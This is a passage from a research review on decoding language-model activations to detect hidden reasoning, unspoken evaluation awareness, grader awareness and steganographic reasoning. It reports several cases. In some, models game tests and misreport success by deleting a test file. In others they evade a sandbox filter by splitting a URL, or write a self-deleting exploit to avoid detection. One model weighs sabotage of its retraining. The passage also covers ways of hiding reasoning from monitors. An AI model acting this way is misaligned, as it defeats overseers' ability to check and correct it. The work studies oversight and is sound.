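How often models can combine two facts without writing down the middle step depends heavily on the kind of fact. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text, because a model could answer those without the middle step. On the remaining questions, the best models silently combined the two facts 80% of the time when the bridge, the item linking the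 facts, was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned two invented facts from separate documents could not combine them unless they wrote out the steps. They succeeded without writing out the steps when both facts appeared in the same document or prompt, or when one was a real fact from pretraining. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces such failures to the second hop, which models handle reliably only when it stays within the training distribution.

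Some two-hop failures happen because the model runs out of layers. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026), Biran and colleagues found that models identify the bridge entity in early layers and resolve the second hop in later ones. Copying an activation from a late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of wrong answers, which suggests that the needed information was often present but appeared too late for the remaining layers to use. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes looped architectures as a remedy. If that works, the looping that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses would give decoders more hidden steps to follow.

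Filler tokens can help a model do more computation without writing it down. Brauer and colleagues put filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers 1 to 50, between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, this raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Both are large open models that had no reinforcement learning for chains of thought. Ryan Greenblatt had earlier found the same effect in commercial models. For example, 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

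An overseer can't prevent this just by refusing to insert filler. Kimi K2.5, a later reasoning model, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts when Brauer and colleagues gave it examples and told it not to reason in words. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its score on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

### What the NLA case studies establish

The couplet about the carrot shows that an NLA can name a concept that affects later text. To test whether Opus 4.6 was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit" at the line break, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. The researchers then added the difference between them, $\Delta$, to the model's real activation $h$ at the line break:

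$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The steering strength is set by $\alpha$. At 0.5 or more, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat."

The experiment may also have a simpler explanation, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. A vector made from text about mice might just make the model more likely to say "mouse", whatever it had planned. Even if the model did plan to say "rabbit", that plan is one concept at one position, so we learn little from it about chains of steps.

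An intermediate result is easier to see in an experiment with a rigged code tool. The experimenters asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with the tool, which they had set to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that number. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model noticed the discrepancy and did not plan to deceive.

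They checked this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how strongly features inside the model affect an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem. The model's final answer drew on both this earlier result and the tool's output, but more strongly on the earlier result. The decoder had suggested where to look, and the graph gave evidence that the answer depended on the stored 491. Neither method showed how the model had calculated 491.

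Opus 4.6 also sometimes writes correct working but gives a wrong answer. In one example, its written calculations consistently gave 24, yet it kept answering 48 and sounded increasingly frustrated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this answer thrashing. They suspected that the model had memorized math problems with incorrect answers, and they used an NLA to investigate. A decoder suits this case because the chain of thought doesn't show where the 48 came from. Finding 48 in the activations before the model had calculated anything would favour memorization over an arithmetic slip. Confirming memorization would still require finding the faulty problems in the training data, and showing that the memorized number was overriding the 24 would require an intervention.

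### One layer and one position at a time

An NLA reads one layer, and each of its descriptions covers one position. If a model works out Carmen's 30 a few layers above the one the NLA reads, the description at that position can't include it. Descriptions at later positions can't include it either until the model writes a token, because the result has no other way to reach the lower layers. A result that forms below the NLA's layer may be used and fade before it gets there. If the model spreads a result over several tokens, each activation may contain too little of it to recognise.

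The couplet illustrates how much the layer can matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the whole activation at the line break with the reconstructor's "mouse" version. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. For Haiku 3.5, they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning, and the replacement consistently produced "mouse". The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison of layers, but it is consistent with the audit in which the output of an NLA for a later layer never mentioned the idea behind Haiku's trained habits.

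The choice of token position can matter just as much. In one safety test, Opus wrote that it suspected a test, but this suspicion didn't appear in the descriptions of the neighbouring tokens. Reading every position takes a lot of compute because each description is about 500 tokens long. For a 10,000-token transcript, this would produce about five million tokens of description for one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat that transcript length as roughly the practical limit.

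Even complete coverage would yield only separate descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs currently can't show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model is carrying out. A reader might infer from the descriptions that 30 and 40 led to 70, but the descriptions themselves wouldn't show that.

Activation oracles are less restricted because they can take many activations at once. Bauer and colleagues found that their oracle for Qwen3-8B did better with activations from five neighbouring layers than from the best single layer. The number of positions mattered more in another test, which asked an original-recipe oracle to explain why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the final activation alone and 2.10 from the last 50. Qwen itself scored below 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text.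 This is some evidence that the oracle did more than reconstruct the text, although only the oracle had been specially trained to answer this kind of question.

No published benchmark appears to test whether NLAs or activation oracles can recover a known chain of hidden results in the right order. Chalnev's arithmetic test didn't involve a chain, but his decoder missed even a single two-digit answer, which is a reason for caution. The best evidence on hidden chains comes from the logit lens and a newer, related method.

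### Recovering hidden values from rows of dots

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to the filler positions, where the text contains only dots. One of their equation problems gives ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. The model has to compute 102, 81 and 243 without writing them down, then answer 164.

The method needs no labels or training. It runs the lens at every filler position in the upper half of the model's layers and subtracts each token's average probability across examples, which removes tokens that score high regardless of the example. It adds up the resulting scores over these layers and positions and keeps the top 50 tokens. A second language model is given this list but not the question, and guesses which values the first model was working with.

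The table gives results for DeepSeek V3. The recovery scores cover only problems the model got right, and a value counts as recovered if it is among the top two tokens or top two guesses.

| Task | Accuracy without and with filler | Hidden value to recover | In the top two tokens | Guessed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54%, 72% | The age | 84.8% | 94.3% |
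| Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21%, 24% | Both atomic numbers | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61%, 70% | The name of the city or element | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Equations | 31%, 61% | The middle value, such as 81 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

Some of Sonnet's success on the atomic numbers comes from its own knowledge. The token lists contain pieces of element names, and a model that sees "tungsten" can supply 74 without finding it in the list. Brauer and colleagues tested for this by replacing the two correct numbers in each list with random ones. The rate at which Sonnet named both correctly fell from 82.3% to 39.2%. They conclude that Sonnet mostly selects numbers from the list, which fits the drop, but the remaining 39.2% shows that a decoder can add information the activations may not have contained.

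The equations avoid this problem because their variable names are meaningless and their numbers are random. Sonnet adds almost nothing on the equations, and the lens alone finds the middle value in 82.1% of cases. With the top ten tokens instead of the top two, the lens finds each value from the starting number to the answer in 51% to 97% of cases. This is the most direct evidence that a decoder can recover several hidden results of one calculation in an ordinary model.

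However, adding up scores over all layers and positions loses the order of the values. An overseer who applied this method to the example would get a list containing 102, 81 and 243 without knowing which came first. Brauer and colleagues did recover an order, but only by looking for values they already knew. When the task was to add two atomic numbers, the first number was most readable early in the dots and the second later, while the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the sum wrong, the two numbers could still be decoded but their sum could not, so an overseer could tell that the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

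To test whether the answer depended on these values, they copied the model's stored activity at the filler positions from one problem (the donor) into another. Both problems added the same number to different facts. The donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th, but the model gave it only 6.4% of the time. The activity at the filler positions clearly affects the answer, but the model usually doesn't switch to the donor's answer, perhaps because it still has access to the original question.

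In a further test, copying only the 12 positions where the lens could often read the first of two atomic numbers produced 93% of the effect of copying all 53 positions. The other 41 had little effect. At least for this task, the lens had therefore found the positions that the answer depended on.

### Intermediate steps at successive layers

A model with no filler has to fit the steps into the layers at one or a few positions. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a version that corrects for changes between layers. They call it the Jacobian lens. It starts from the average effect that a small change in an activation has on the final layer, at the same position $t$ or any later one $t'$:

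$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $h_{L,t'}$ is the final-layer activation, and the average runs over positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the output matrix gives a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, by contrast, tends to show the output rather than the intermediate steps.

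Opus 4.5 correctly answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the Jacobian lens, the results of the three steps (21, 42 and 49) rose together at first. Then 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the model, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last layers. Activation patching found that the same depths mattered for the answer, so for this problem there is evidence of the values' effect as well as their order.

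They also tested whether the model's answer depended on the intermediate concept by swapping that concept for another. The Jacobian lens gives each token a direction in the activations. For the question about the animal that spins webs, they exchanged the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged. Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the new concept's answer in 54% of cases on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

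The "spider" direction might already contain some information about the answer, 8, in which case the swap would change the answer without changing any reasoning. But swaps of the bridge entity worked best about 17% earlier in the layers than swaps of the answer. This suggests the model used "spider" before it computed 8.

A similar swap gives stronger evidence of planning than the carrot couplet does. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet wrote a line ending in "the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the planned "fight" for "light", the line ended in "the morning light". The swap changed "coming" to "morning" before the model reached the rhyme, so it did more than replace the last word.

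### When the answer shows up first

Values don't always become readable in the order of the reasoning. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops that GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. If the models took the hops in order, each bridge entity should become readable before the next.

On four-hop questions, Llama showed the reverse order at the last token of the question. The final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, the third bridge entity at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4. The answer at the last token was also readable earlier than the first bridge entity was at the question's subject, where that entity appeared at layer 5.6. The inversion was absent on two-hop questions and grew stronger with more hops.

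Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls many related facts at once, at several positions, and that later layers select among them. Anyone who assumed that the decoded order matched the order of the steps would get the reasoning backwards. The decoder may cause part of this pattern, because the noisy text that Patchscopes produces from early layers can contain the right name by accident. But filtering out suspicious outputs didn't remove the inversion for Llama's four-hop questions, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation.

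The arithmetic results are consistent with this. A model may have been trained on enough text about a film and its director to retrieve the director's country without first identifying the director. It is much less likely to have memorized that ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 is 49. The order of the readings should therefore be more trustworthy for calculations with unfamiliar numbers than for chains of well-known facts.

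### Computation that the lens doesn't capture

The Jacobian lens reads only a small part of an activation, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. About 25 token directions are meaningfully active in it at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of an activation's variance. Yet the J-space matters a great deal for multi-step reasoning. When the researchers divided the representation of a bridge entity in two, swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger part outside it did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they stopped that change from spreading back into the J-space.

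An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves more variance unexplained than the whole J-space accounts for, so it could in principle score that well without describing any of the intermediate results that the model reasons with. The couplet and calculator examples show that NLAs do describe some of these results, but a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that they will.

Removing the strongest J-space directions from Sonnet 4.5 reduced its accuracy on two-hop questions to near zero, but barely affected its accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice tests. On grade-school math problems, the removal reduced accuracy much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Writing out the steps apparently lets a model store in text what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, the J-space isn't involved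 in most of what a model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

This is fairly encouraging for overseers, since the multi-step reasoning they most want to read seems to pass through the part of the model that is easiest to put into words. But some computation bypasses that part, and the lens can then mislead, for example by showing a concept that the model isn't using for the task. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to.

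The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet continues a passage, it can break the lines at about the right width, which requires some count of characters, yet no numbers appeared in the lens as it did this. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet for the count directly, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

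Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need the J-space automatic, and compare them to things people do without deliberate focus. The comparison doesn't help much in predicting what a lens will miss, because they find that the division isn't always intuitive and suggest defining automatic tasks as those that don't depend on the J-space. An overseer would have to test whether each behaviour of concern depends on it. Numbers need particular care, because swapping small number words often failed to change the answer. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the J-space in a form that doesn't match the number tokens.

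## What do decoders show when the written reasoning leaves something out?

A model's written reasoning can be readable and still omit that the model suspects it is being tested. Researchers call this unverbalized evaluation awareness. It matters because a safety test is only informative if the model behaves as it would in real use. Anthropic has used NLAs to look for this suspicion in several Claude models, and on most tests has found more signs of it in the activations than in the text. These readings are much harder to check than a decoded 30 in an arithmetic problem, because nobody can observe what the model believes.

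What models write has become a poorer guide to whether they suspect they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran on two successive Claude models. When the institute asked the models about an interaction afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of an evaluation unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the unprompted text would have concluded that the newer model was less suspicious.

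### Suspicion that doesn't reach the text

One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether a model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's descriptions included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

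To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Opus's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and ran the NLA on them. A language model graded each description for signs of evaluation awareness. If any of the 50 showed signs, they counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This shows the grader applies the researchers' definition reliably, but not that the descriptions are true.

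The definition is also fairly broad. The grader was supposed to ignore descriptions that mention only a task's subject or format, so a reference to an Indian chemistry exam did not count. But "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" did count, because GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions. A model could recognise the style of a benchmark without concluding that anyone is testing it.

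The researchers applied this measure to seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 tests, and Opus never voiced a suspicion on seven of those 10. According to Anthropic, the rate was 16% on a test of whether Opus takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It was under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

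Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the comparison on 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The NLA flagged two of them, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so it had apparently picked up the topic rather than a suspicion of being tested. The researchers treat the resulting 4% as an approximate noise floor and therefore count evaluations above 5%. With only 50 transcripts, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A rate slightly above 5% could therefore be noise, while the 26% on SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain that way.

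### Checking the measure without the right answer

The researchers couldn't compare the NLA's output with Opus's actual belief, so they changed things that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. For example, they compared tests with real use, because Opus should suspect a test more often when it is in one.

They also steered Opus by taking the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt, then adding this difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, including two benchmarks where Opus never wrote about a test, steering towards testing raised NLA-measured awareness and steering away lowered it.

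Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, one GPQA question gave measurements from a chemical sample and four lettered options. In the rewrite, a chemist asked for help identifying a compound they had just made. NLA-measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

Each check could succeed even if the NLA didn't reveal the model's belief. Test transcripts differ from real conversations in wording and format, so a decoder that only recognised test-like text would also tell them apart. Rewriting a prompt removes some of the same cues. Steering avoids this problem but puts the concept of testing directly into the activation that the NLA reads, so the NLA could mention testing whether or not the model's belief had changed. The results show that the NLA responds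 to test-related content in the activations. They are consistent with the NLA tracking belief, but we can't determine from them how much of that content the model believes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unverbalized evaluation awareness, but they treat the measure as relative, better suited to comparing evaluations or versions of the same evaluation. If the NLA flags 20% of transcripts, that doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. The rate also depends on the arbitrary choice to sample 50 tokens and flag a transcript if any one of them is a hit.

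The NLA can badly underestimate how often Opus suspects it is being tested. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that simply read the text. This was the only evaluation on which Opus wrote about its suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, so it allowed the best comparison between the NLA and explicit statements. The NLA fell short partly because 50 tokens sampled from a response of several thousand can easily miss a short passage about a test. But denser sampling might not solve the problem, since the NLA missed the suspicion even at neighbouring tokens.

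Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA to the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. A model that rereads the whole transcript may work out that it was being tested even if it hadn't noticed at the time, and a deceptive model may lie. They speculate that the verbalizer is less able to draw its own conclusions because it receives only one activation.

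### Reasoning about the grader

A model in training may also think about how its work will be scored without writing that down. Anthropic describes two such cases in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the task did not allow macros, Python or scripts, but the model used macros anyway and put an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. It never wrote about a grader, but one of the NLA's descriptions of the variable included the phrase "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Other descriptions mentioned what a grader would probably check.

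The script alone could have made a careful reader suspicious, because the variable is false and has no function. The NLA supplied a motive, which is the hardest part to verify. The verbalizer could have inferred that motive from the variable's name, and Anthropic did not test whether reasoning about a grader caused Mythos Preview to add the variable.

In the other case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, arguing that removing a file was different from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion. The written reasoning never referred to grading, but the NLA descriptions of about 10% of the tokens did, and some of them mentioned a possible penalty for deleting tests. But the system prompt had mentioned a reward for passing tests, so some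 of these references may reflect the prompt.

Anthropic also searched the activations with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a fixed set of learned features. Anthropic found a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. It is inclined to trust the NLA here because the NLA's output mentioned grading at so many tokens, and it suspects that the sparse autoencoders never learned the relevant feature.

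Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied grader awareness more directly in a toy experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number. As in the earlier experiments with hints, the comparison shows that Opus left out something that affected its answer. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had registered the reward, treated the request as a possible alignment test and was still choosing between odd and even numbers.

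The researchers then edited the descriptions at the end of the line of code, changing "reward" to "penalty", and made a steering vector from the edit as they had with the rabbit and the mouse. Adding this vector at a single token increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did. This is stronger evidence than the couplet, because the edit changes the incentive without introducing the word that Opus goes on to produce. But the thought of a penalty might also make a model follow the user's instructions more closely in general. A control using a penalty unrelated to even numbers would help rule this out.

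Opus's preference for even numbers is also fragile. It changes with small details of the prompt and with numerical differences in how the computation runs. The researchers report that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API, so outsiders would struggle to repeat it.

A larger study of grader awareness appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic again ran an NLA on 50 random tokens per transcript, this time from coding tasks used in training. A Claude grader distinguished between registering that a grader exists and considering how to exploit it. Exploitative awareness appeared almost only in training environments that Anthropic had separately classified as being at high risk of such exploitation. Both kinds of awareness became more common during training. A monitor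 that read only the chain of thought also flagged more episodes over time, but far fewer than the NLA did.

Anthropic then tested whether the model's internal representation of a grader affected its behaviour by steering the model away from that representation. The steering vectors came from contrasting prompts, so the test didn't depend on the NLA being right. The steered model was less likely to present minor decisions as judgment calls, praise its own conduct or announce that it had followed instructions. Its training reward for behaviour also fell, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. These results provide some of the causal evidence missing from the Mythos Preview cases, though mostly for superficial habits and in a different model, a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the final one.

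### What audits of later models found

Decoders became a larger part of Anthropic's audits during 2026. In February, Anthropic listed activation oracles among several interpretability methods it was trying out on Opus 4.6. By June, NLAs were the main tool in an automated search for conflicts between what Mythos 5 wrote and what its activations contained. Probes ran on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. A Claude-based pipeline picked out the most concerning transcripts, and a Claude investigator then examined them with the NLA. These examples show what a decoder can suggest, but they don't measure how often the model's written reasoning leaves something out.

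Some decoder findings add little to what a reader could learn from the text. In one simulated task, Mythos 5 was told not to access the internet directly. After the sandbox blocked a web address, the model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. It then split the address into fragments that the filter wouldn't recognise. The NLA described this as a trick to get around the filter. That contradicts the model's innocent explanation, but anyone who understood the command could have reached the same conclusion.

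The decoder is more useful when the action has a plausible innocent explanation. An early version of Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files, so it designed an exploit that would delete itself after running. The model wrote in a code comment that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean. The NLA's description of the step was "cleanup to avoid detection", and sparse autoencoder features for concealment and manipulation were also active. The NLA's description is more credible because these features support it.

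In another case, the NLA's descriptions pointed to a motive that the visible text didn't suggest. Mythos 5 had to search a knowledge base exhaustively but stopped after one search. The descriptions referred to an exhausted token budget, although a counter in the prompt showed 2.43 million tokens remaining, so the NLA wasn't simply copying the prompt. Anthropic suggests that a mistaken association with running out of tokens contributed to the early stop, but it did not test this by changing the activations.

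A simulated conversation about retraining is harder to interpret. Mythos 5 calmly refused to consent and promised not to sabotage the process, but the NLA's descriptions included "weighing sabotage" and described the company as an adversary. Anthropic warns against treating these descriptions as the model's real views, because the conversation was about the model's autonomy and its objection to retraining. An NLA could produce the same descriptions even if the model had considered sabotage and rejected it.

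Anthropic compared three ways of measuring evaluation awareness in Mythos 5. It ran an NLA on 300 tokens per transcript and measured what share of the descriptions showed awareness, ran probes on the same tokens, and asked the model afterwards how likely the transcript was to be a test. All three gave higher scores to tests than to real Claude Code sessions, and higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but they agreed only weakly with one another. On tests built from real coding sessions, the probes gave scores close to those for actual use, while the NLA and the follow-up question gave markedly higher ones. Anthropic can't tell whether the methods capture different kinds of awareness or are just noisy.

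Mythos Preview had shown the same problem. Anthropic ran the NLA at the start of each of the model's turns in simulated audits, after removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. The NLA found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, usually with no mention of it in the text, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In real Claude Code sessions, the rate was about 0.3% of roughly 2,700 turns. A probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the NLA. These rates can't show whether awareness rose from one Claude model to the next, because Anthropic counted transcripts for Opus 4.6, turns for Mythos Preview and individual tokens for Mythos 5.

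A model's unwritten suspicion that it is being tested may affect how it behaves. When Anthropic suppressed representations of evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. But this kind of steering can have other effects. In the later system card, Anthropic notes that one of its testing vectors may also change how friendly and conversational the model is.

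### A model that marks its suspicion

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing labels by training a model to signal when it suspected it was being tested. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models, called X100, that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from writing about tests or the symbol in its reasoning. When a system prompt identified it as an X100 model, it used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, but in only 14.8% of real conversations from the WildChat dataset.

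The model's use of the symbol seems to depend on more than the format of the question. When told in the system prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation, the model used the symbol less than 1% of the time on every dataset tested. Training also made the model openly discuss tests much less, although on some capability benchmarks it still recognised a test question in up to 20% of its reasoning traces.

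The researchers then asked an activation oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The oracle came from the original Qwen model, so it had not learned what the symbol meant. The researchers gave it an activation from before the symbol appeared and compared how strongly it favoured each answer. They tested the Jacobian lens and probes in the same way. The table gives AUROC scores for the activation just before the model began reasoning, which was generally the best place to read.

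| Dataset | Activation oracle | Jacobian lens | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real conversations | 0.562 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| BBH, reasoning tasks | 0.716 | 0.777 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench, harmful requests with cues of a test | 0.702 | 0.657 | 0.512 |
| Triggers, agent tasks edited to hint at a test | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.632 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

None of the methods was reliable across all four datasets. The scores are probably optimistic, since Donnelly and colleagues tried several versions of each method and reported the one with the best median on the same data. The BBH scores are also hard to interpret because the opening word of the prompt predicts the symbol almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.973.

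The oracle's special training seems to have helped very little. When the researchers chose the best wording and layer for each version, the oracle scored 0.632 and the version with the trained weights switched off scored 0.580. The untrained version's median was only 0.362, so comparing the oracle's best score with that median exaggerates the improvement. The oracle might have done better with several activations at once, as Bauer and colleagues' oracle did.

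The labels may also count some correct readings as errors. The trained model tends to use the symbol on prompts where the original Qwen model recognises a test question, but not on those where the original suspects the user is trying to test it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original model wrote about this suspicion 14.0% of the time, while the trained model used the symbol only 5.0% of the time. If the trained model still has some of these suspicions without marking them, an oracle that detected them would be marked wrong.

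Even so, the results are discouraging, because the model relies on conspicuous cues and openly marks its suspicion in its answer. A model that concealed its suspicion completely would probably be harder to read. Donnelly and colleagues did not test an NLA, the method behind Anthropic's findings, so it is unknown whether one would do better on their labels.

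## Can decoders read reasoning that is encoded or disguised in the text?

A chain of thought written in cipher can be unreadable even though the model's activations still contain it in English. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) showed this with the logit lens, and it seems to be the only direct test of a decoder on encoded reasoning. Reasoning disguised as text about something else is a harder case. Current models can rarely do this, which is good for oversight but leaves researchers with few examples for testing decoders.

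### Hidden messages and hidden reasoning

Hiding information in a text is easier for a model than reasoning in encoded or disguised text. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) therefore distinguishes encoded and steganographic reasoning from steganographic messaging, in which a model hides information it already has.

Suppose a user asks for advice on growing tomatoes, and the prompt also contains the numbers 30 and 40. If the model only hides the numbers in its advice, it has hidden a message without doing any reasoning. If it solves Carmen's puzzle problem step by step in a cipher, it is doing encoded reasoning, and anyone can see that the text is strange. In steganographic reasoning, the model uses the tomato advice as a scratchpad. It hides the 30 in the text, then the 40, and reads both back to get 70, while the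 text still looks like gardening advice.

The distinction between ciphered reasoning, hidden messages and steganographic reasoning matters for the kind of safety case that Schulz proposed in 2025, which argues that a model isn't doing some dangerous reasoning because none appears in its chain of thought. Steganographic reasoning would defeat this argument, because the chain would look complete and harmless. An overseer who finds a chain in cipher at least knows not to rely on it. Hidden messages could help models collude, but models don't reason in them. Earlier experiments had shown models learning to hide messages or encode their reasoning when training penalised what a monitor could read, and Schulz and colleagues wanted to know whether steganographic reasoning was likely to follow.

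### How hard is it to learn?

The experimenters had models answer an ordinary request while tracking something else, such as which of five cups hides a ball after a series of moves. The models had to hide the result of each move in the answer. In the messaging version, the prompt supplied the results. The experimenters turned off the models' separate chain of thought and had another model, GPT-5-mini, rate how suspicious each answer looked.

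| How the models learned | Encoded reasoning | Hidden messages | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt, eight frontier models | Improved on answering directly for GPT-5.5 only | Several models were accurate and inconspicuous | No model did better than when answering directly |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters | Learned almost at once | Learned in about 100 steps | 69% of hidden values correct after 760 steps, with chance at 50% |
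| Fine-tuning on correct examples, six models | Learned within 200 steps | Learned in 300 to 2,100 steps | Learned in 900 to 10,200 steps in 6 of 11 runs |

In the fine-tuning row, "learned" means that 95% of the hidden values were correct. Models that learned steganographic reasoning needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they did for messaging. Two of the five failed runs stopped at twice the messaging budget, so longer training might have succeeded.

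The unsuccessful models usually got the first few values right and guessed the rest. Schulz and colleagues think these models worked out the early values internally and then wrote them into the text, which is hidden messaging rather than encoded reasoning. They suspect the models struggle because, in a single forward pass, a model has to recover the last value, update it, hide the new one and still write sensible advice.

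The exception was a packing puzzle in which the model tries several ways of filling a bag and picks the best. The choice of combinations to try is arbitrary, so the model can use it to hide information without making the answer worse. GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden value through 24 steps and got the final result right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered directly. The other eight models in that test failed. With reinforcement learning, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen learned the task in about 20 training steps. The experimenters told a Qwen model more than ten times larger how to hide the values, and it learned to do so even when the reward depended only on the final result.

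To check that models were using the hidden values, the experimenters corrupted one partway through. Beyond the first three or four steps, no successful model returned to the true sequence, and most carried the error forward into later values.

Schulz and colleagues call their results an upper bound because they taught the behaviour explicitly and the hidden tasks were simple. The bound applies only to the models they trained, which were mostly small or mid-sized. They tested frontier models only by prompting, and in both the prompting and reinforcement learning experiments, the more capable model was the one that succeeded. They also point out that AI agents' transcripts are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names, so the packing puzzle may be less unusual than it looks.

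### What current models can do when asked

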